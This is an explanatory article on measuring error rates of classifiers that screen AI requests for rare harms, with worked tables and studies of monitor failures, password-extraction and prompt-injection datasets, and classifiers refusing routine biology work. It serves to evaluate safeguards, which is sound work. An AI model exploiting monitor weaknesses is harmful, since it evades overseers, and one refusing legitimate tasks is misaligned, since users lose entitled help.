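# Reporting error rates for classifiers of rare harmful requests, and whether those rates hold on live traffic

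## What the classifier decides and how its errors are counted

Companies that offer large language models to the public run automated checks on users' requests, including misuse classifiers. A misuse classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model itself, that reads a request and labels it harmful or benign under a written policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares its classifier for nuclear weapons to an email spam filter, but the harmful requests are rarer than spam. A rare-harm classifier is meant to flag the very few requests that seek help with something like building a weapon or attacking a computer network. Almost everything else it reads is homework, code and ordinary conversation, which it should label benign.

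The classifier can err by letting a harmful request through or by flagging a benign one. Because benign requests far outnumber harmful ones, flagging even a tiny fraction of the benign requests can produce far more errors than there are harmful requests.

### Where the classifier sits and what a flag triggers

Some classifiers read only the user's request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a "probe", a small model that reads the internal activations the language model already computes while processing a prompt, so it adds very little computation. Other developers check more than the request. For GPT-5, OpenAI scans user messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens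 the request and reply together. Anthropic's current checks also cover what the model reads along the way, so a web search result or an attached file can trigger a flag even if the user never typed the offending text, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

A classifier's placement determines the unit in which its errors are counted. If a classifier wrongly flags one benign request in a thousand and its errors are independent, a user who sends twenty benign requests in a conversation has roughly a 2% chance of at least one false flag, about twenty times the rate per request. Some harmful conversations look harmless one message at a time, and a classifier that reads single messages is unlikely to catch them. All rates below are per request.

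What happens after a flag varies. Claude Opus 5 may pass a flagged cybersecurity request to a less capable model, but it blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning. Either can happen before the reply begins or partway through it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also lists adding instructions that steer the reply, warning the account holder, and closing the account. A flag may also send the request to a slower, more accurate classifier, in which case a false flag uses some extra computation and the user may never notice. OpenAI also uses human reviewers with expertise in biological threats, who can ban a user and in extreme cases notify the police. An error rate that is acceptable when a flag leads to further review could be far too high when a flag leads to a ban.

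The consequences of a miss also vary. In preparing its Astra model for release in 2026, OpenAI placed classifiers between the model's trained refusals and a later, offline search for misuse. The model may still refuse a harmful request that the classifier misses. The classifier's error rate is therefore not the failure rate of the whole system, and a reader should check which one a developer has published.

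A classifier's error rates can depend on which of its outputs count as flags. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by the software firm ImproveIT Solutions, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, gambling harm and bullying. The service returns graded recommendations, from "none" and "monitor" up to immediate intervention. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended doing something about it, such as sending it to a moderator. Counting "monitor" as a flag could give fewer misses, and perhaps more false flags, from the same outputs.

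### What counts as harmful

To count errors, an evaluator needs a correct answer for each request, and that answer comes from the written policy behind the classifier. A *harmful request* here is one that the policy requires the classifier to catch. Every other request is benign.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier on its Fable 5 model covers "dual-use" biology, meaning work with both beneficial and dangerous applications, including virology and toxicology. When a legitimate virologist sets off the classifier, the flag is therefore correct under the policy. Anthropic also maintains a safety margin around the covered topics, where it blocks requests that are very likely benign. Those blocks are false positives that the company deliberately accepts.

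Tuzhykov had to draw similar lines for fraud. In that study, a victim's account of a scam still in progress counts as harmful, because a moderator should step in, while an account of a scam that is over counts as harmless. Moving that line changes both error rates even if the classifier stays the same. Published rates from two studies are therefore comparable only to the extent that the studies define harmful content in the same way.

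### The four outcomes

Each request with a correct label and a decision falls into one of four cells. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier misses 5% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the benign ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the number of false flags is rounded to the nearest hundred.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
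| Harmful | 95 (caught) | 5 (missed) | 100 |
| Benign | 10,000 (false flags) | 9,989,900 (correctly passed) | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,095 | 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

All the basic rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate (FNR) | missed ÷ all harmful requests | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | false flags ÷ all benign requests | 10,000 ÷ 9,999,900 ≈ 0.1% |
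| Prevalence | harmful requests ÷ all requests | 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001% |
| Flag rate | flagged ÷ all requests | 10,095 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.101% |
| Precision | caught ÷ flagged | 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.94% |

Many sources report *recall* or "detection rate" instead of the FNR. Recall is the share of harmful requests caught, so it equals 1 minus the FNR, or 95% here. Some sources combine the two error rates into balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign requests passed.

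The classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and flags only 0.1% of benign ones, yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. People tend to find this low precision surprising. It arises because 0.1% of ten million benign requests is about 10,000, while 95% of a hundred harmful requests is 95. The flags are still useful to a reviewer, who would find one harmful request in about every 106 flagged, compared with one in every 100,000 when reading traffic at random. But if an operator banned every flagged user, almost all of those banned would be innocent.

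The FNR and FPR each use a single row of the table, the harmful requests or the benign ones. Adding more benign requests of the same sort leaves both rates where they were. Precision mixes the rows, so it depends on prevalence. Writing *p* for prevalence:

precision = *p* × (1 − FNR) ÷ (*p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

With *p* at 0.001% this gives the 0.94% above. On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, the same classifier, with the same FNR and FPR, has a precision of 99.9%. The difference comes entirely from the mix of messages. Tuzhykov's results show the same effect with real outputs. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), about half of them harmful, the service had a precision of 95.7%. Tuzhykov then calculated what precision would be if only 1% of messages were harmful, which is still a thousand times the prevalence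 in the example here. Using the pessimistic end of the uncertainty on both error rates, Tuzhykov got 8.3%.

The flag rate is easy to measure, since an operator only has to count flags, but it carries almost no information about misses when harm is this rare. In the example, it is very close to the FPR (0.101% against 0.1%). If the classifier stopped catching anything harmful, the flag rate would fall only to 0.100%, a change too small to notice on a dashboard.

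### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and a cut-off called the *threshold* turns that score into a yes-or-no decision. In the probes that Kramár and colleagues built, the score lies between 0 and 1, and the system flags a prompt when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more prompts, both harmful and benign, so the FNR falls or stays the same while the FPR rises or stays the same. Raising it has the opposite effect.

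The next table applies three thresholds to the 10 million requests. The middle row repeats the earlier example, and the error rates in the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | FNR | FPR | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1% | 1% | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| As in the example | 5% | 0.1% | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
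| Higher | 20% | 0.01% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |

Moving from the middle row's threshold to the lower one catches four more harmful requests and adds about 90,000 false flags, or about 22,500 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed harm would be and how a flag affects the person who receives it, neither of which error rates measure.

Developers weigh false flags against missed attacks differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a separate validation set. It gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts, 5 to the miss rate on attacks, and 2 to the false-positive rate on "hard negatives" (benign requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened). One extra percentage point of false flags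 on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it favoured high recall over precision in its biological safeguards for GPT-5. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its second-tier monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. That precision depends on the mix of examples in the test, so it is not an estimate of the share of live flags that are correct.

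A classifier with a good risk score can still make errors if its cut-off is badly placed. On Tuzhykov's English gambling-harm messages, the service's risk score separated harmful from harmless perfectly, so some cut-off would have made no errors on that test set. Yet the service's recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful messages. Those misses came from how the service turned scores into actions, which a recall figure alone would not have shown.

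Unlike moving the threshold, retraining a classifier can reduce both errors at once. Anthropic says that its August 2026 update to Fable 5, for which it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. It gives no figure for missed harmful requests, saying only that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. Fewer fallbacks help users, but a developer could get a similar drop just by raising the threshold and missing more harmful requests. To tell whether the classifier improved or only traded one error for the other, a reader needs the FNR and the FPR from before and after the update, each pair measured at the threshold in use.

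### Where the test examples come from

An evaluator can fill in the four cells using three kinds of material:

- A *split test set* consists of examples held back from the same collection that supplied the training data.
- An *authored test set* consists of examples that people or a language model wrote for the test.
- A *sample of live traffic* consists of requests that real users sent to the deployed service, which someone then has to label.

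Live traffic is the obvious source of test data because it is what the classifier will face, and using it is often practical for benign requests. Kramár and colleagues' benign test data include real prompts to Google products with personal information removed, but their attack prompts come from cybersecurity experts or language models.

Harmful requests are much harder to get from live traffic. With 100 harmful requests in 10 million, a random sample of 100,000 contains one on average, and someone has to read through the sample to find it. Reading only the flagged requests takes far less work, but it finds only the 95 harmful requests that the classifier caught. Estimating the FNR also requires finding the 5 it missed, which are somewhere among nearly ten million passed requests. Reading live traffic also raises a privacy problem, because users have not agreed to have strangers read their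 conversations to improve a developer's estimate. In some fields, the people who could label a request properly are not free to explain their labels.

Anthropic faced both problems with its nuclear classifier, which it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to keep certain information classified and Anthropic had to protect user data, so neither could simply hand over real cases, and they used an authored test set instead. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated others, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to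 spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it mislabelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign, which is the FNR.

Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all the labels in this test were correct. Precision was 100%, so all the errors were misses. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a higher share than in any real service's traffic. This is a sensible way to build a test, because a set with realistic prevalence would contain almost no harmful prompts to miss. But only the FNR and FPR have any chance of carrying over to deployment, because precision and overall accuracy depend on the mix of prompts, which the testers picked.

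Even the FNR and FPR hold on live traffic only if the test prompts resemble what users send. A split test set closely resembles the training data, so it overstates the performance of a classifier that has learned patterns specific to that collection. An authored test set reflects its authors' idea of what misuse looks like. Anthropic found that real traffic was more complex than its synthetic prompts. After deployment, its nuclear classifier flagged some conversations that turned out to be about events in the Middle East.

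A developer with a classifier and a set of test examples has two questions to answer, and so does anyone asked to trust the results. The first is which figures the developer should report, for which groups of examples, and with how much uncertainty. The second is whether those figures predict how many harmful requests the classifier will miss, and how many benign ones it will flag, on live traffic.

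## Choosing the summary figures

Accuracy, the share of all requests that a classifier labels correctly, is the most familiar summary figure, but it is nearly useless for rare harm because it can rank a program that never flags anything above one that catches most harmful requests. In the example of 10 million requests with 100 harmful ones, the program that never flags anything labels 9,999,900 requests correctly, so it is 99.999% accurate. The example classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests but is only 99.9% accurate, because it also flags 10,000 harmless ones.

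The reason is visible in the formula, with *p* again standing for prevalence:

accuracy = *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

When *p* is 0.001%, the FNR has almost no effect on the result. When harm is common, the FPR has little effect instead. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) studies attack detectors on a public collection of traffic from internet-connected devices, where only about 2% of the 46.8 million raw records are benign. A detector that called every record an attack would be about 98% accurate there, even though it would flag all the benign traffic.

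### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the harmful and the benign requests equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − FNR) + (1 − FPR)) ÷ 2

Prevalence does not appear in this formula, so the example classifier scores (95% + 99.9%) ÷ 2 = 97.45% whether harmful requests are half of the total or one in 100,000. A program that flags nothing scores 50%, and so does one that flags everything. Setting *p* to one half in the formula for plain accuracy gives the same expression, so balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have if half of all requests were harmful. Some studies instead report Youden's J, which is recall minus the FPR. It equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so it gives the same information on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

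Averaging the two rates discards the difference between them. The three invented classifiers below all have a balanced accuracy of 95%. The counts are for the 10 million requests, and the larger ones are rounded.

| FNR | FPR | Caught, of 100 | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99 | 900,000 | 0.01% |
| 9% | 1% | 91 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | about 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

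The classifier in the top row catches nine more harmful requests than the one in the bottom row and raises 890,000 more false flags. Few operators would be indifferent between them, yet their balanced accuracy is the same. A one-point rise in either error rate lowers balanced accuracy by half a point, but here a point of FNR is one request and a point of FPR is about 100,000. Ranking classifiers by balanced accuracy therefore treats one missed request as being as bad as about 100,000 false flags. That ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, so it depends on how rare harm is, not on anyone's judgment of the two errors, and it grows without limit as harm gets rarer. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), which deals with rare events such as loan defaults, raises this objection to balanced accuracy and several other common measures.

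Real classifiers tie in this way too. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared programs that check whether sources support a piece of text. On one dataset, two programs had the same balanced accuracy, but their accuracy rates on supported and unsupported text were swapped. The paper recommends publishing a breakdown of the errors. Developers of harmful-request classifiers should do the same by reporting the FNR, the FPR and the threshold alongside balanced accuracy. Readers cannot work out the two error rates from balanced accuracy alone, and the rates hold only at the threshold used to measure them.

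### Open classifiers on biology tasks

A test from August 2026 shows how far these figures can diverge on real classifiers. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran six openly available classifiers on 33 "red-team" tasks, which they should flag, and 40 routine research tasks, which they should pass.

The tasks came from a benchmark described in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen subject experts wrote its 46 red-team and 61 routine tasks. The red-team tasks are fictional, and recognising the hazard in each requires analysing the attached biological data. The routine tasks come from published research and often mention pathogens or toxins. For its own test, LatchBio included the data files in the text each classifier read, ran every task three times and took the majority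 verdict.

The table gives two of the classifiers, with two trivial programs for comparison.

| | Red-team tasks caught, of 33 | Routine tasks refused, of 40 | Correct, of 73 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 43 | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 8 (24%) | 11 (28%) | 37 | 48% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 33 | 40 | 33 | 50% |

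gpt-oss-safeguard's plain accuracy is slightly above 50%, lower than that of a program that flags nothing. Its balanced accuracy, 48%, is more informative. It is below 50% because the model flagged a slightly larger share of routine tasks than of red-team tasks, so its flags carried no useful information on this set.

Mistral's Shieldstral returns a score and leaves the threshold to the user. LatchBio found that the threshold with the highest accuracy flagged nothing and got 40 of 73 tasks right. A developer who tuned the classifier on accuracy alone would have effectively switched it off. Lowering the threshold would not have made it useful, because even the most aggressive setting caught only 24% of the red-team tasks and refused more than half of the routine ones.

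Llama Guard 4 had the best balanced accuracy of the six, but only by refusing 22 of 40 legitimate tasks. LatchBio also checked the categories it assigned. It assigned the indiscriminate weapons category 34 times on routine tasks and 3 times on red-team tasks, and it labelled most of the red-team tasks it caught as code interpreter abuse. All the figures above count a flagged red-team task as caught, whatever its label. That may be fine for an operator who only blocks requests, but it would matter to one who uses the label to pick a reviewer.

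These results are weak evidence of how the same classifiers handle openly dangerous requests, because the benchmark's designers made the red-team tasks hard to recognise from the wording. Several of the classifiers were also tested outside the categories they were built for, and LatchBio could give an explicit biosecurity policy to only two of them. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that they measure how strict a system is, so Llama Guard 4's 55% refusal rate is a false-positive rate only under a policy that permits all forty tasks.

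Wintermute and colleagues tested complete systems, in which a provider's filter sits in front of a model that can also refuse. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, so its balanced accuracy was below 50%.

### Precision, F1 and the mix of examples

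Most published comparisons of safety classifiers lead with other figures. A common one is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false flags)

Another summary figure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the correct labels. It is 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect ones. The next table gives these figures for the example classifier (FNR 5%, FPR 0.1%) on a test set in which half the requests are harmful and on the 10 million requests.

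| Figure | Half harmful | 0.001% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.45% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97.45% | 97.45% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 0.94% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Precision is the figure to give when people will review the flagged requests, because it determines how much of their time goes to innocent users. It has to be measured on live traffic or recalculated at a realistic prevalence, as Tuzhykov does.

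F1 is harder to defend. It leaves out the benign requests that the classifier correctly passed, and it can reward indiscriminate flagging. On an evenly split test set, a program that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, scored 19 safety classifiers on pairs of harmful and harmless texts. If their messaging examples are evenly split, as this pairing suggests, Llama Guard 4's F1 of 62.1% on them is lower than the score for flagging everything. Kang and colleagues also report recall and the FPR, which would make such a program easy to spot. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assessed 32 measures against two desirable properties, and F1 was the only one that had neither.

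Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) argue in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* that the MCC is the better summary of the four cells. Its fall to 0.09 in the table reflects the many false flags, which balanced accuracy misses. But *Mind your prevalence!* expresses the MCC as a function of recall, the FPR and prevalence, so neither an MCC nor an F1 value from a half-harmful test set applies to live traffic.

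The mix can even reverse a comparison. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models to spot attacks in one collection of industrial network traffic, then ran them without retraining on data from two other networks, Gotham and WUSTL. They scored each model by F1, once on samples they call balanced and once with attacks at their natural share. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 10% of the "balanced" samples for Gotham and about 37% for WUSTL, rather than half. The table shows the results for one of the models, a decision tree. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags everything, calculated from the attack shares.

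| Test data | Attack share | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham, "balanced" | about 10% | 56.3% | 10.1% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gotham, natural | 10.6% | 56.7% | 10.7% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL, "balanced" | about 37% | 97.6% | 36.3% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| WUSTL, natural | 7.3% | 97.6% | 7.2% | 0.13 | 0.14 |

WUSTL looks much easier than the other network on the "balanced" samples, but harder when attacks appear at their natural share. This reversal occurs for all four models, although their recall hardly changes. Hakim and colleagues conclude that scores from balanced samples overstate how well a deployed detector would perform.

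As the last column shows, the decision tree never beats a program that flags everything, and its published figures imply that it flagged about 99% of the benign traffic on WUSTL. Its apparently respectable F1 of 0.53 is due almost entirely to the share of attacks in the sample. Its balanced accuracy, calculated from the same figures, is within about a point of 50% in all four rows. Another model, a small recurrent network, has a balanced accuracy of about 65% on Gotham and 33% on WUSTL, whichever sample is used. So the reversal comes from using F1 on samples with different attack shares, and balanced accuracy would have been the better summary in this study.

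### The FNR at a fixed FPR

Balanced accuracy still cannot distinguish the three classifiers that tie at 95%. A fairer test is to set each classifier's threshold so that all three flag the same share of benign requests, and then compare their false negative rates.

Comparing classifiers at a fixed, low false positive rate can overturn a ranking based on accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested language models as safety classifiers that either wrote out their reasoning before the verdict or answered directly. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. At its default threshold, one fine-tuned model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts when it reasoned, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold tightened to flag at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts when it reasoned (an FNR of 86.2%) and 40.0% when it answered directly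 (an FNR of 60.0%).

This happened because reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. The model gave one harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. When some safe texts score that high, a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through many unsafe ones.

The fixed FPR has to be low enough for the service to handle the resulting false flags. An FPR of 1% is conventional in research, but in the example it would produce 100,000 false flags, so 0.1% or lower would be more relevant. Measuring a rate that low takes many benign test requests.

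An evaluator can also compare false-flag rates at a fixed recall. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures how often language models refuse biology questions of varying risk. According to Applied Scientific Intelligence's website for the project, the nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts also refused between 3% and 91% of benign ones. These figures are for whole systems, but the same comparison works for classifiers.

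The threshold an evaluator picks for such a comparison may differ from the deployed threshold, so a report on a live system still needs the error rates at the deployed threshold.

### Areas under curves

A developer can use the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve to judge a classifier's scores before choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the FPR at every possible threshold. The area under it, usually called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. In LatchBio's test, Shieldstral's AUROC was 0.41, so it tended to score routine tasks as more dangerous than red-team ones, which is why no threshold helped.

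The ROC area does not depend on prevalence, which is an advantage when choosing between early versions of a classifier. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* compares a range of measures at different prevalences and favours the ROC area.

The ROC area is a poor guide to a deployed classifier because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, any FPR above 1% means more than 100,000 false flags, and that range covers 99% of the curve's horizontal axis. The area can also barely change while the error rates at the threshold in use change drastically. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes, the type of classifier that Google built, to flag about 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model under each probe with an updated version, without changing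 the probe or its threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the ROC area changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. On 10 million requests, that rise in FPR would increase false flags from about 101,000 to 1.5 million.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which makes false flags far more visible when harm is rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using it. Unlike the ROC curve, however, it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 positive cases, first alongside 100 negatives and then 1,900. The ROC area does not change, but average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, drops from 0.918 to 0.463. The score for random guessing also drops, since it equals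 the prevalence. A precision-recall area is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states the share of harmful examples in the test set.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, takes the sensible position that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is always preferable. Both areas can be calculated only if the classifier gives scores. Kang and colleagues left out the precision-recall area because many commercial classifiers return only a verdict.

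### Putting a price on each error

All of these figures leave open how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. A cost-weighted error makes that judgement explicit. If one missed harmful request is as bad as *K* false flags, then

total cost = *K* × missed + false flags

Google's weighted average of error rates is a relative of this, with the weights on rates instead of counts. Applied to the three classifiers that tie on balanced accuracy, the formula gives these costs, in units of one false flag:

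| FNR / FPR | *K* = 10,000 | *K* = 100,000 | *K* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 9% | 910,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 9% / 1% | 190,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,100,000 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 109,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,910,000 |

When *K* is 100,000, which is the weight balanced accuracy gives a miss relative to a false flag at this prevalence, the three classifiers do equally well. At lower values of *K*, the classifier with the fewest false flags is best, and at higher values, the one with the fewest misses is best. A *K* of a million may be reasonable if a miss could contribute to a mass-casualty attack and a false flag only sends a request to a second classifier.

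The same reasoning can show whether a classifier is worth running. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit, which credits catches and subtracts false positives at an agreed exchange rate. The example classifier, with 95 catches and 10,000 false positives, is better than no classifier only if the benefit of one catch outweighs the harm of about 105 false positives.

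*K* is a judgement, and two careful people could easily choose values that differ by a factor of a hundred. Using a single *K* also means counting every miss as equally serious, which is rarely accurate for a policy that covers many kinds of request. A developer who publishes a cost should therefore state the *K* and prevalence used to calculate it, along with the two error rates, so that a reader who disagrees can recalculate it.

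## Composing the test set and reporting by source

Any summary figure describes a classifier's performance on one set of examples, and a different set can give a very different result. At the same threshold, the cyberattack probe that Google DeepMind selected missed 2.41% of one group of attack prompts and 42.46% of another. A useful report therefore explains how the developer assembled the test set and gives separate error rates for each source of examples.

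### Splitting one collection

The simplest way to make a test set is a random split, in which the developer shuffles a labelled collection, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. A classifier that does poorly on this test will probably fail elsewhere too, because the test data is so close to its training data. A good result is much weaker evidence that the classifier will work elsewhere, because collections of harmful requests often contain many versions of the same request, and shuffling puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set.

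*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Sixteen chatbots had answered every question in its data, so the same question could appear 16 times. Splitting the rows at random could put the same question in both the training and test sets. A judge could then learn in training that the question tends to draw harmful replies, and label the test replies correctly without assessing them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of leakage on a different task, detecting vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked. Those were exact copies, so near-copies would probably raise F1 less.

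The remedy is to split by group. *Do Encoders Suffice?* put all rows with the same question on the same side of the split. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, kept each prompt together with its five dialect paraphrases. A grouped split is an improvement because it estimates the error rate on new requests from the same collection, but it works only if the developer knows which examples belong together.

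When nobody has recorded the groups, developers search for near-duplicates, and what they find depends on the method. *TAP* (2026) first checked that no test prompt shared its opening 60 characters with a training prompt. A second check compared numerical representations of the prompts' meaning and still found two near-duplicates among 144 test prompts. The paper acknowledges that its classifier may also benefit from patterns that run through the whole benchmark, which neither check would remove.

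*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports 99.4% recall on malicious instructions hidden in documents. The test set of these instructions contained no near-duplicates of the training set, and about 80% of its four-word sequences were new, but the two sets shared attack templates by design. The recall figure therefore measures how well the detector recognizes familiar templates in unfamiliar text, and is little evidence of how well it would detect new templates.

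Similarity scores also cannot show whether an overlap affected the result. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains classifiers to monitor AI agents, tested this by training another model on filtered data. Performance did not drop systematically, so overlap in the descriptions of the agents' tools probably does not explain the original result. This test requires an extra training run, but it provides better evidence than a similarity score.

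### Holding out whole sources

Even with a perfectly grouped split, the training and test sets share authors, formatting and collection methods. To remove this overlap, a developer can hold out every example from one source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared random splits with holding out one dataset at a time, using 18 public datasets of attacks and benign text with about 105,000 examples in all. For probes on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with held-out datasets.

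The drop varied a lot between datasets. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to extract a password that a model is protecting. Accuracy on it was 99.5% with other Mosscap examples in the training data and 79.4% without them. On a dataset called safeguard, the corresponding figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The two tests drew different samples from each dataset, so the comparisons are slightly uneven, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

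The gap is probably due to stylistic cues that reveal the label. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign text, so a classifier could label those texts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, because removing the 14 identified shortcut features barely changed performance.

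Holding out sources also shows how much error rates vary between them. At one fixed threshold, Fomin's probe missed 9.2% of the requests in AdvBench and 57.2% of those in HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. On benign sources, it flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the Enron emails. No single one of these rates would safely predict the error rate on a dataset outside the eighteen tested.

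This method can also mislead, because holding out a dataset does not make it new if it shares prompts with the others. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) therefore measured how many examples in each candidate source shared a run of 13 words with the rest of the pool, and how close each example was to its nearest neighbour. Fomin notes that the held-out result may also be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the datasets are unlike live traffic.

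### Who wrote the harmful examples

Experts can write requests that clearly fall under the policy and label them reliably. The error rate on these requests shows whether the classifier catches what the policy's writers had in mind. But a small group of experts shares ways of wording requests that real users may not use.

Freshly written prompts cannot have been in a classifier's training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier overall, did 57.2 percentage points worse on the new prompts. The paper suggests that the model had overfitted to public benchmarks or even trained on them. But it also describes the public prompts as openly harmful and the new ones as dependent on context, so the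 new prompts may have been harder as well as unfamiliar. Only new prompts written in the same style as the public ones could separate the two effects.

Language models can write test prompts cheaply and fill categories for which real examples are scarce. The main danger is that the test prompts will resemble the training prompts, especially when the same pipeline produced both. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports its classifier's results separately for each test set, with the number of examples in each. The FNR was 4.1% on the paper's own synthetic set and 20.6% on requests from Aegis-2.0, a public safety dataset. The FPR also rose, from 5.3% to 15.9%. Different labelling rules may explain some of the gap, but a reader who saw only the synthetic results would expect a much better classifier.

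Synthetic examples are not always easier to classify. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), four detectors averaged 13.5% accuracy on trolling scenarios generated by language models, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% on two existing benchmarks. *NodeSyn* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on exchanges that began with questions about self-harm. One classifier flagged 4.16% of exchanges when a generic language-model pipeline had written the questions and 2.08% when people had, while another flagged almost the same share in both cases. These flag rates are not error rates, because many of the replies may have been harmless, but they still show that no standard correction can convert results on synthetic examples into results on human-written ones.

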